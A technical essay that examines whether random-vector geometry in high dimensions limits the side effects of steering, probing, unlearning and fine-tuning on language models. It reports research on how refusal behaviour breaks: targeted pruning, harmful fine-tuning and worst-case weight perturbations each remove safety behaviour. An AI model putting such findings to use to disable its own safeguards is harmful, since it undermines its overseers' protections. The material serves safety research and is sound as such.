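# When high-dimensional randomness arguments mislead safety estimates about neural network interventions

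## Interventions on neural networks and the geometry of random vectors

Two directions picked at random in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Researchers who modify neural networks use this fact to estimate side effects. They reason that because the behaviour they want to change is unrelated to the behaviour they want to keep, and the network represents both in a huge space, changing one should hardly affect the other. For instance, someone who makes a language model write more formally would conclude that it will still refuse to help with weapons, since formality and refusal are unrelated.

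This argument gives a reason not to expect collateral damage, meaning the unintended loss of behaviour, knowledge or safety. It is attractive because nobody can test everything a large model does, and a geometric argument covers the untested behaviours as well as the tested ones. The geometry is sound and takes about a page to derive, but whether it applies to a trained network depends on two assumptions that the mathematics does not establish.

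### What researchers change inside a network

A neural network's weights are numbers learned during training. A language model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input, so they change with the input. The gradient of the loss, a measure of error, is a vector with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training consists largely of adjusting the weights in small steps against the gradient.

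Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors in sequence, using the vectors of other tokens. Researchers call these changing vectors the residual stream. In the standard design, they have the same number of coordinates at every block, and people usually call this number the dimension of the model's activation space. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists it as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the seven-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and 12,288 for GPT-3. Weight space has far more dimensions, one for every weight.

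Steering changes a model's activations as it runs. Researchers add a fixed vector, the steering vector, to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour towards a property such as honesty or a formal tone. They often compute this vector by taking the average activation on prompts that show the property and subtracting the average on prompts that lack it.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's activations without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the results to estimate whether some property is present, such as a harmful request in the input. Another intervention could shift the activations and cause the probe to misclassify them.

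Unlearning aims to remove the influence of one body of data, the forget set, while preserving performance on another, the retain set. It usually does this by changing the network's weights. The forget set might contain texts on dangerous virology, and the retain set texts on ordinary biology.

Gradient projection also concerns weights, and it is meant to prevent collateral damage. Before applying an update, the researcher removes its component along certain protected directions, leaving a step perpendicular to them. If g is the update and u is a protected unit vector, the projected update is g − (g·u)u.

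In each case, something moves along one direction and something else depends on another, and the question is how much the two directions overlap.

### The angle between two random vectors

The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate, add up the products (the sum is the inner product, u·v) and divide by both lengths:

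cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for orthogonal vectors, which are at right angles. Vectors are nearly orthogonal when their cosine is close to zero. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to a share of one per cent.

Now draw two vectors of length one at random, with every direction equally likely. Rotating both together does not alter the angle between them, so one may turn the space until the first vector points along the first axis. The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, because its length is 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square must average 1/d. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, get through this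 proof in one line. The result is

E[cos²] = 1/d

where E stands for the average over random draws. For d = 4,096 the average squared cosine is 1/4,096, and its square root, the root-mean-square cosine, is 1/64, or about 0.016. That is an angle of roughly 89.1 degrees. In the weight space of a model with seven billion weights the same formula gives a typical cosine of about 0.000012.

Squaring the cosine matters because positive and negative values otherwise cancel. The plain average is zero in every dimension, so it can't be used to measure near-orthogonality. A blog post, *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant*, illustrates near-orthogonality with 1,000 random pairs in 100 dimensions, whose cosines average 0.00043, but the average would be near zero in three dimensions too. The root-mean-square cosine does measure near-orthogonality, and in 100 dimensions it is 0.1.

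A small average still leaves room for an occasional large value, and for a safety estimate the occasional large value is what counts. Vershynin, in *High-Dimensional Probability*, proves that the chance of a cosine of t or more is at most 2·exp(−t²d/2). Counting large negative cosines as well doubles the bound:

P(|cos| ≥ t) ≤ 4·exp(−t²d/2)

The bound has this shape because of how a random direction can be generated. One draws d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and divides the resulting vector by its length, which is very nearly √d. The first coordinate therefore behaves like a normal number divided by √d. The tails of the bell curve fall off as exp(−x²/2), and substituting x = t√d gives the exponent in the bound.

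With d = 4,096, the bound on the probability of a cosine beyond 0.1 in either direction is about five in a billion. In three dimensions, the cosine is uniform between −1 and 1, so its absolute value exceeds 0.1 for 90% of pairs and 0.5 for half of all pairs. If the first vector points to the north pole of a globe, a cosine within 0.1 of zero means that the second points to a latitude less than six degrees from the equator. That belt covers a tenth of the surface of an ordinary globe, but practically all of the surface of a sphere in 4,096 dimensions.

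Random vectors are seldom *exactly* orthogonal, though. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, gives an upper bound of 2δ√d on the chance that the cosine between two random vectors lies within δ of zero. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 13 per cent of pairs have a cosine below 0.001 in absolute value. An estimate that assumes random vectors should therefore allow for some overlap, of the order of 1/√d.

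Overlap also adds up when there is more than one direction to protect. Bandeira and colleagues state that the share of a random unit vector's squared length lying in the span of k fixed, mutually orthogonal directions concentrates around k/d, where d is the dimension of the space. If a behaviour depends on 100 such directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, about 2.4 per cent of a random vector's squared length lies in their span. That component has a length of about 0.16, ten times the typical overlap with a single direction.

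All of this assumes that every direction is equally likely. Describing other cases requires the covariance. The covariance of two varying quantities X and Y is the average product of their deviations from their means, E[(X − E X)(Y − E Y)]. It is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. For a random vector, the covariances of all pairs of coordinates form a matrix, Σ, which determines how much the vector varies along any direction. A distribution that spreads equally in all directions is isotropic; any other is anisotropic.

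Vershynin shows that for two independent draws from the same mean-zero distribution, the expected squared inner product equals the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix Σ. For unit vectors, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. If they are uniformly random, Σ has 1/d on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so the sum is d × 1/d² = 1/d. The sum is larger if the same total variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The participation ratio, an effective count of the directions a set of vectors uses, measures the size of this effect.

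### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions that are all exactly at right angles to one another. If the angles can deviate slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions can grow exponentially with d. The tail bound is enough to prove this. Suppose we draw N random directions and add up, over all pairs, the chance that a pair exceeds the permitted cosine. If the total is below 1, there is some chance that no pair exceeds it, so a set of N such directions must exist. The chance for each pair shrinks exponentially with d, so the total can stay below 1 even when N grows exponentially with d.

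*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) shows that n random unit vectors in d = 8 ln n / ε² dimensions, rounded up, will all have pairwise cosines within ε of zero with probability at least one half. This d grows only logarithmically with n, so at ε = 0.1, each doubling of n adds about 555 dimensions.

"Exponentially many" can still mislead at the sizes of real models, because the number of directions depends heavily on the permitted cosine. At d = 4,096 and a permitted cosine of 0.1, the recipe guarantees only 167 directions, fewer than the 4,096 in an exactly orthogonal basis. Vershynin's sharper tail bound raises the figure to about 19,800, and doubling the permitted cosine to 0.2 then raises it past 10¹⁷. At a permitted cosine of 0.01, the argument guarantees nothing useful, since about half of all random pairs overlap by more than that.

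Luisto similarly complains that, in 768 dimensions, direct use of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the classical theorem in this area, guarantees only 13 directions with cosines up to one third. The true capacity is much greater. Luisto estimates that between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions are achievable in practice with cosines up to 0.1. The exact maximum is unknown because the problem is related to sphere packing, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions.

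Superposition is the hypothesis that neural networks use this room. A network in superposition represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is in French" or "mentions a city") than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and tolerating slight overlap between the directions. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* rightly treats as suggestive evidence of superposition, not proof. For example, the post *how much superposition is there* describes a synthetic benchmark that packs 16,000 features into 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension.

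How much real models rely on superposition is unsettled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis for its features as sparse autoencoders, which were developed largely to separate superposed features. This suggests that superposition is less pervasive inside those layers, but it does not settle how features share the residual stream, where most steering and probing takes place.

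### The two assumptions

Drawing a claim about collateral damage from this geometry requires the random-direction null model, the assumption that an intervention points in a uniformly random direction relative to whatever must be protected. Only one of the two vectors has to be random. A refusal direction, for example, can have any structure, as long as the steering vector is equally likely to point in any direction relative to it.

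But high dimension is not a substitute for that randomness. In the 100-dimensional simulation above, *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* also tests random vectors whose coordinates are all positive. Their average cosine is 0.639, an angle of about 50 degrees. As the dimension grows, this average tends to 2/π, or about 0.637, rather than to zero.

The other assumption is that a small cosine means a small effect. For a linear probe with coefficients w, adding a steering vector v to the activations shifts the probe's output by exactly

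w·v = ‖w‖ ‖v‖ cos(w, v)

and a small change Δ to the weights shifts a loss with gradient g by approximately g·Δ, which factors in the same way. The cosine is one of three factors; the lengths of the two vectors, and so the size of the intervention, are the others. For anything in the network that is not linear, the formula is an approximation that holds for small changes.

Under both assumptions, the estimate is easy to calculate. Suppose a probe's coefficient vector has length 1 and a steering vector has length 10, both in 4,096 dimensions. If the two vectors pointed in the same direction, steering would shift the probe's output by 10. If their directions are random relative to each other, the typical shift is 10/√4,096 = 10/64, or about 0.16.

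## The case that high dimension limits side effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of data, such as maths problems or medical notes. Developers often fine-tune models whose safety training taught them to refuse harmful requests, and they want to know whether the refusals will survive. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets out a reassuring answer, which it calls the prevailing explanation, before rejecting it. On this view, only a small set of weight directions governs safety and the model has billions of weights, so "standard geometric intuition predicts" that an update for an unrelated task will be nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions, and therefore safe.

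Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) hold a version of this view in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They propose that benign fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on data similar to the model's original training data, does no more damage than random noise in the weights. They reason that benign fine-tuning aims to improve the model, so it should hurt existing abilities less "than blind random noise". This claim is more cautious than the random-direction null model because it allows the update to have any structure, as long as it does no more harm than a random update would.

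### The same argument for steering, unlearning and probes

The same reasoning applies to steering. Suppose a model has a refusal direction, a direction in activation space that largely governs whether it declines a harmful request, and somebody adds a vector to the activations to make the model's tone more formal. If this formality vector is random relative to the refusal direction, in 4,096 dimensions it would typically have to be 64 times as long as a vector along the refusal direction to shift the activations equally far in that direction. Adding a vector that long would probably ruin the model's text before refusal shifted that far.

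The argument predicts even smaller side effects for unlearning, because unlearning changes a model's weights, which can number in the billions. Suppose an unlearning update points along the gradient of the forget-set loss, and the retain-set gradient has the same length but a random direction. In a model with seven billion weights, the retain-set loss then typically changes by about 1/84,000 of the rise in the forget-set loss, and is as likely to fall as to rise.

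Gradient projection deliberately removes an update's overlap with protected directions instead of relying on chance to keep it small. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies it to safety training, with the gradients for general abilities such as reasoning and coding as the protected directions. Projecting a random update would be pointless, because a few dozen directions among billions hold almost none of its length. People who use projection presumably expect more overlap than chance would give.

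For probes, the claim is that many can read the same activations without interfering with each other. If language models store concepts in superposition, as Luisto assumes, and each probe reads one concept's direction, shifting the activations along another concept's direction hardly changes the probe's output. The effects of several shifts also partly cancel, because random overlaps are negative as often as positive, so the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of shifts. If one steering vector moves a probe's output by 0.16, a hundred independent ones of the same length would typically move it by 1.6 rather than 16.

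Concept directions can be at right angles to one another even when token embeddings overlap. Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 between the token embeddings of the smallest GPT-2, whereas random vectors would average zero. But a token's embedding may combine many concept directions, as Luisto points out, and two tokens that share some of those concepts will then overlap.

### The expected damage from a random update

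Springer and colleagues turn the fine-tuning version into a theorem, their Theorem 4.1. They measure a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, and they count any fall in this average as damage. They also assume that the model matches the ideal responses perfectly before fine-tuning. That is unrealistic, but it simplifies the algebra. At a perfect optimum no small change can improve the skill, so the gradient is zero and the damage begins with the squared term. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

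damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here F is the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's responses are to its weights. To build it, draw a response y from the model for a prompt x, and take the gradient of the log-probability of y with respect to all n weights. Multiply every pair of entries in that gradient, which gives an n × n table, and average the tables over many prompts and responses:

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

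For any unit direction v, the number vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which log-probabilities change as the weights move along v. It is also the curvature of the damage along v, so a small step does almost no damage when vᵀFv is zero and more as it grows. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least sensitive, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, Tr(F). Springer and colleagues estimate compressed versions of F and find a few large eigenvalues followed by a steep drop, which fits the idea that safety depends on few directions.

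The theorem concerns an update of length η in a uniformly random direction g, so Δθ = ηg and the damage is ½η² gᵀFg. Written out, gᵀFg is the sum of Fᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ over all pairs of coordinates. When i and j differ, gᵢgⱼ averages zero, because flipping the sign of one coordinate of a random direction gives an equally likely direction. When they coincide, gᵢ² averages 1/n, just as it did for the squared cosine. Only the diagonal of F survives, with each entry divided by n, and the diagonal adds up to the trace:

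E[damage] ≈ η² Tr(F) / (2n)

The curvature along a random update is therefore close to the average over all n directions, most of which are nearly flat. About d/n of the update's squared length lies in any fixed d-dimensional subspace, including a sensitive one. By the theorem, the probability that this share differs from d/n by a relative error of more than ε shrinks exponentially as ε²d grows.

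Suppose a model has a billion weights and a sensitive subspace of 100 dimensions. A random update of length η has about 100/10⁹, or one ten-millionth, of its squared length inside the subspace, give or take about 14 per cent of that figure. The component inside the subspace has about 0.0003 of the update's length. If all 100 sensitive directions have curvature λ and all the others have none, the expected damage is 5 × 10⁻⁸ λη². An update of the same length lying wholly inside the subspace does ½λη² of damage, ten million times as much. A random update would have to be about 3,200 times as long to do the same damage on average.

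Assuming that the other directions have no curvature can understate the expected damage. Springer and colleagues also bound the damage by a multiple of (d/n)η²λₘₐₓ, where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue. Their proof includes a second term for curvature outside the subspace, but the stated bound omits it. If each of the billion remaining directions has a curvature of only λ/1,000,000, they contribute about 1,000λ to the trace, compared with 100λ from the sensitive ones. The expected damage is then eleven times larger. It is still minute, but most of it comes from directions that nobody would have listed as sensitive.

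### Evidence from pruning

The argument holds only if safety depends on a small part of the model. Much of the evidence for this goes back to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), in which Wei, Huang and colleagues pruned two Llama-2 chat models by setting some of their weights to zero. They first estimated how much zeroing each weight would change the loss, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. Then they zeroed the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. In the seven-billion-weight model, zeroing 2.4 per cent of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from zero to 92 per cent, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell only from 0.58 to 0.51.

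Springer and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' study as showing that deleting a random 3 per cent of the weights has a negligible effect, but the study's written account of random deletion is less reassuring. When Wei and colleagues deleted a random 10 per cent as a baseline in another experiment, accuracy fell below 0.5 and safety declined noticeably. Deleting weights is also a poor stand-in for moving in a random direction, because it always pulls the weight vector partly towards zero. Deleting a random tenth of the weights gives a cosine of about −0.32 between the change and the original weight vector, which is far larger in magnitude than a random direction would typically give in a space with billions of dimensions.

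Two other results from the same study count against the argument. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-ranked safety weights without sparing those that ordinary tasks need, accuracy fell to about 0.35, so safety and general ability apparently share many weights. Freezing the safety weights during fine-tuning also did little to protect safety. With 67 per cent of the weights frozen, the model still complied with 89 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, compared with 94 per cent when nothing was frozen.

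Later evidence is mixed. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, trace refusal to particular neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) in several model families. Suppressing the heads that respond to harmful input disrupted refusal later in the network. Rescaling the weights of this circuit in six models improved safety rates under attack by 26.5 per cent and reduced accuracy by 1.7 per cent, so changing a few components can have modest side effects when researchers choose them well. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tests the stronger premise that safety occupies its own linear subspace of the weights, separable from general learning, and concludes that it does not.

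### Evidence from random noise

Adding random noise to the weights is a more direct test. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved four open chat models, each with seven or eight billion weights, along random directions, scaling the step in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted refusals. All four models stayed safe within a region around their original weights, which the paper calls a safety basin, and abruptly became unsafe beyond it. The choice of direction made little difference. For one model, averaging over three directions gave nearly the same result as averaging over eight. The models' general ability declined gradually from the start.

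Some behaviours were far more fragile. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, often stopped working after a slight random change to the weights. This is good for safety, but it also means that a small random change can greatly disturb a specific behaviour.

Chen and colleagues later added a statistical test. For Qwen2.5-7B, they conclude with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the safety score intact when the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Such a test takes little compute, since 44 random directions without a failure would be enough. The conclusion still allows nearly a tenth of all directions to be harmful.

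High dimension does less work in these results than one might think. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n weights has a total length of about σ√n, and if one substitutes this for η in the theorem, n cancels:

E[damage] ≈ σ² Tr(F) / 2

With a fixed amount of noise per weight, extra dimensions give no protection by themselves. Chen and colleagues find that larger models tolerate more noise, but under the formula this would be due to a smaller trace, not the larger n. The experiment does show that the model can tolerate a very long random step, with a total length of about 840 for seven billion weights at σ = 0.01.

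Chen and colleagues' scoring method also hides some of the change. The flat region appeared when they marked each answer right or wrong, but the curve was smooth when they measured likelihoods. Inside the basin, the wording of answers often changed while the mark stayed the same. Theorem 4.1 is about log-probabilities, so a flat pass rate does not confirm its formula. The pass rate may still be the more relevant measure for someone who only needs the model to keep refusing.

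Chen and colleagues also compared random noise with actual fine-tuning. They moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along three fine-tuning directions, each rescaled to the length of the noise. Moving toward an official fine-tuned version of the same model had much the same effect as random noise. The safe region was narrower along the direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca. Along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful examples, maths, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as they did under random noise, but safety collapsed quickly, which the random estimate did not predict.

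A smaller experiment gives some support to their proposal that noise tolerance limits the damage from benign fine-tuning. They trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, adding noise to the weights throughout training. It tolerated random noise better than a normally trained copy and lost less ability when fine-tuned on Alpaca. This suggests that robustness to random noise and robustness to fine-tuning go together, at least in a model of that size.

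### Averages and guarantees

Springer and colleagues call their theorem a null model, and it is useful even to critics of the argument because it gives the overlap to expect by chance. Without that figure, a measured overlap is hard to interpret. Suppose that 1 per cent of a fine-tuning update's squared length lies in a 100-dimensional safety-sensitive subspace of a billion-weight model. Though small, that share is 100,000 times what would be expected of a random update, so the update is plainly not random relative to safety. Springer and colleagues make a similar comparison. They expect random updates to cause slow, smooth damage, so they take the sudden failures that other researchers have reported as a sign that real updates have structure.

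A null model is also a check on measurements. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that studies of random noise treat weight space as isotropic, when in their experiments a model tolerates much longer steps in some directions than in others. As part of their case, they compare cosines with a random baseline they report as 0.0085. Across all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model, the typical random cosine is 0.000012. A value of 0.0085 would be typical in roughly ten thousand dimensions, so they must have computed it in a much smaller space or in some other way. It is therefore not the chance level for the whole model.

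The theorem's estimate is an average over random directions. The damage in a particular direction can reach ½η²λₘₐₓ, an expression that does not contain n. Chen and colleagues used optimisation to search for the worst direction, with perturbations of the same length as the random noise. In every model they examined, performance collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. They suggest that the large number of weights, which makes a typical direction harmless, may also make the worst direction more harmful.

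A guarantee for every direction is possible, but it covers only tiny changes. Chen and colleagues take one from randomised smoothing, a technique that studies a model's average score under random noise instead of the score of the model itself. If that average is p when the noise has standard deviation σ, then after any change of length L to the weights it is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. For the safety of Qwen2.5-7B they report p of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With those figures the guaranteed score drops to one half once L reaches about 0.0038. The random noise that the model withstands in the same test has a length of about 250, which is some 65,000 times greater.

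## The case that activations and gradients use too few dimensions for the argument

The estimates so far mostly divide by the number of coordinates, which is right only if every direction is equally likely. Activations and gradients from a trained network vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others, and two vectors concentrated in the same directions overlap more than the null model predicts. Critics of the randomness argument would therefore divide by the effective dimension, the number of directions along which the vectors vary substantially.

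### From coordinates to effective dimension

Take two independent vectors x and y from a distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. By Vershynin's result, the average of (x·y)² is the sum of the squared entries of Σ, which equals Tr(Σ²), the trace of Σ multiplied by itself. The squared length of each vector averages Tr(Σ), the total variance. A typical squared cosine is therefore

E[(x·y)²] / (E‖x‖² E‖y‖²) = Tr(Σ²) / (Tr Σ)²

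The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal components. Tr(Σ) is their sum and Tr(Σ²) is the sum of their squares. Turned upside down, the fraction is the participation ratio, which *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) defines for a network's activations in both forms:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) = (Tr Σ)² / Tr(Σ²)

So the typical squared cosine is 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio. If k components share the variance equally and the others have none, PR is k. If all 4,096 components have equal variance, PR is 4,096 and the typical squared cosine is 1/4,096, the same as in the null model.

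With 4,096 coordinates and a participation ratio of 20, the typical cosine is 1/√20, or about 0.22, instead of 0.016. The corresponding angle is 77 degrees instead of 89. If the steering vector and the probe's coefficients in the first worked example both followed this covariance, the probe's output would typically shift by 2.2 instead of 0.16.

The formula divides one average by another, which is not quite the same as averaging the squared cosine. The two agree closely when the vectors have similar lengths.

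A shared mean raises the overlap further. Suppose every vector is the sum of a fixed vector μ and a random part with covariance Σ, and let m be the mean's share of the average squared length. If the random part has no special tendency to point along μ, the typical squared cosine becomes

m² + (1 − m)² / PR

With m = ½ and a participation ratio of 20, this is 0.26, and the typical cosine rises from 0.22 to 0.51. Extra dimensions don't reduce the first term, so the typical cosine would still be 0.5 even if the random part were isotropic in 4,096 dimensions. Luisto's average cosine of 0.27 between GPT-2's token embeddings is an effect of this kind, because once each embedding is scaled to length one, the average cosine between pairs is the squared length of their mean. But the mean cancels when researchers subtract one average activation from another, as they often do to compute a steering vector.

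### The gradient of a weight matrix

A linear layer multiplies its input activations x by a weight matrix W. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A small increase in Wᵢⱼ changes output i by xⱼ times that increase, so the loss changes at the rate δᵢxⱼ. For one token, the gradient with respect to W is therefore the matrix of all products δᵢxⱼ, called the outer product of δ and x. *MSign* (2026) writes the gradient of a whole layer as the average of these outer products.

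For a second token with δ′ and x′, multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives (δ·δ′)(x·x′), because the sum over rows and the sum over columns separate. The lengths factor in the same way, so

cos(G, G′) = cos(δ, δ′) · cos(x, x′)

where G and G′ are the two gradients. If both sides have a participation ratio of 20 and vary independently of each other, the typical cosine is 1/√20 × 1/√20 = 1/20. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 17 million entries, and for two random directions in that many dimensions the typical cosine is 1/4,096. The gradients overlap some 200 times more than that.

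The null model still underestimates the typical cosine when gradients average over many tokens and cover many matrices, as real ones do. Averaging independent gradients with mean zero shrinks their covariance without changing its shape, so the typical cosine stays at 1/20. If the gradients have a common mean, averaging increases the overlap, because the random parts cancel and leave the mean. Across many matrices of the same size, overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel, and the typical cosine falls by a factor of the square root of the number of matrices. The null model's figure falls by the same factor, so the ratio between the two is still about 200.

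### Two small subspaces can miss each other

Both calculations assume that the two vectors come from the same distribution. Someone defending the randomness argument can reply that this begs the question. A formality vector and a refusal direction come from different data, and two small subspaces of a large space may have nothing in common. If x has covariance Σ₁ and y has covariance Σ₂, the typical squared cosine is

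Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (Tr Σ₁ · Tr Σ₂)

This is 1/20 when both vectors spread evenly over the same 20 directions and zero when they use perpendicular sets of 20. If the two sets are oriented at random relative to each other in 4,096 dimensions, it averages 1/4,096, as in the null model. So the critics have to show that the two covariances share directions, not only that each has low rank.

The typical cosine can exceed the null model's 0.016 even when only a small part of the vectors' variance lies in shared directions. Suppose a fraction s of each vector's variance is spread evenly over the same 20 directions, and the rest does not overlap. The typical squared cosine is then s²/20. If s is one half, the typical cosine is 0.11, seven times the null model's figure. If s is one tenth, it is still 0.022. For gradients, the overlap has to be considered separately for the input and output sides. If the output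 sides share 20 directions but the input sides are random relative to each other, the typical cosine is about 0.0035. That is 14 times the null model's figure, compared with 200 times when both sides share 20 directions.

There is some reason to expect activations from different tasks to share directions, since every behaviour of a model passes through the same residual stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes "massive activations", extremely large values that appear consistently on delimiters and special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. Almost any prompt contains such tokens, so raw activations from unrelated tasks have these directions in common. Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's at the same position may remove these directions, which is another reason the amount of overlap depends on the particular pair of vectors. Most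 measurements of rank cover one distribution at a time, so they show only how large the overlap could be if the directions were shared.

### Measurements of activations

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, made the broadest recent measurement, covering eighteen models from six families. The models have 7 to 120 billion weights and residual streams 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates wide. Guda recorded each model's activations at the last token of every prompt, then removed the direction that directly raises the score of the token the model is about to predict. Guda next removed the strongest principal components across prompts, then the next strongest, leaving thousands of dimensions.

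On prompts with one-word answers, the participation ratio in the ten instruction-tuned models averaged about 4 for the strongest group and 10.5 for the next, and ranged from 33 to 65 for the remainder. On open-ended prompts, the strongest group averaged 13.6. Guda had already removed the directions that dominate the residual stream, so the remainder's figure does not describe the whole stream.

Width made no visible difference to the remainder's participation ratio. The ratio was 40 in the 8-billion-weight Llama model, which has 4,096 coordinates, and 36 in the 70-billion-weight one, which has 8,192. The highest value, about 65, came from a model with only 2,880 coordinates. Guda concludes that greater width adds coordinates without adding effective dimensions. Under the null model, doubling the width divides the typical cosine by √2, which suggests that wider models are safer. If Guda's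 conclusion holds generally, they are no safer, because the participation ratio does not grow with width.

The prompts limit what this experiment can show, however. Centred activations from N prompts span at most N − 1 dimensions, and Guda used sets of 224, 96 and 84 prompts. Even below that ceiling a small sample lowers the participation ratio. The sample's covariance compares each prompt with itself as well as with the others, and a vector's cosine with itself is 1. For independent prompts with activations of similar length, this gives

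1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/N

With 224 prompts, isotropic activations in 4,096 dimensions would have a measured participation ratio of about 212. Correcting for sample size raises the remainder's range from 33 to 65 to roughly 39 to 91. This is still far below 4,096, so sample size alone doesn't explain the low ratios.

The content of the prompts is a bigger concern. The 224 prompts consist of 14 questions, each in 16 wordings produced by switching four features on or off. If a model represented each prompt as the sum of a vector for the question and one vector for each feature, the centred activations would span at most 17 dimensions, however wide the model was. Real activations evidently don't fit this pattern exactly, but a fixed set of similar prompts would still tend to produce similar dimension estimates in narrow and wide models. Guda accepts that what the prompts require of the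 model determines the dimension. The claim about width is therefore well supported for these prompts, but much less so for the full range of text a model handles.

*Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using scenarios with time horizons from one day to 500 years. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the average activations for ten horizons lay close to a one-dimensional curve. Prompts that differ in one respect naturally give activations that differ along few directions.

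The number of dimensions that activations use also varies with depth. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small language models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates on ordinary web text. In the five runs that trained successfully, the residual stream's participation ratio dropped to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last. These ratios correspond to typical cosines of 0.32 and at most 0.12, compared with 0.036 under the null model. Oskin also trained models with extra pressure to make every layer's activations readable as predictions. This reduced the effective dimension of the early and middle layers from about 25 to 14, but the models did as well as before on three standard measures of language ability, so such benchmarks evidently can't show how many dimensions a model's activations use.

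*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracked Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three question sets. At the most compressed layer, attention raised the effective rank by about 5 per cent, while the feed-forward part of the same layer lowered it by about 7 per cent. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) measured the feed-forward activations of a standard model with two billion weights and found that they used less than 5 per cent of their width by around layer 10. That study counted coordinates instead of principal components. If its "energy" is the average squared value of each coordinate, the count can't be lower than the participation ratio of the same uncentred activations, so the activations may be concentrated in even fewer dimensions than the count suggests.

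*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models also use a smaller share of their width in their feed-forward layers. This fits Guda's claim but does not establish it, because the number of directions used can rise while the share falls. If the sample has a fixed number of tokens, the share also has to fall as the width grows beyond that number.

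### Why other measurements find nearly full rank

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million activation vectors of each type, mainly from Llama-3.1-8B on varied text, so sample size was no longer a constraint. After they subtracted the mean, the residual stream had an effective rank of around 90 per cent of its width. Only attention outputs were clearly lower, at around 60 per cent.

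But effective rank and participation ratio are different measures. To get the effective rank, Wang and colleagues take the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. They divide these by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Like the participation ratio, this equals k when k directions are equally strong and the rest are absent. The two can differ greatly when the spectrum is uneven, because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which emphasises the strongest directions, while this measure takes their square roots, which gives more weight to the weakest.

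Suppose one direction out of 4,096 holds half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 4, while Wang and colleagues' effective rank is about 3,900, or 95 per cent of the width. Guda also reports an entropy measure, but computes it from the eigenvalues without taking square roots, which would give 128 here. The typical cosine between two vectors from this distribution is one half, as the participation ratio predicts, so a high effective rank is not evidence that vectors are nearly orthogonal.

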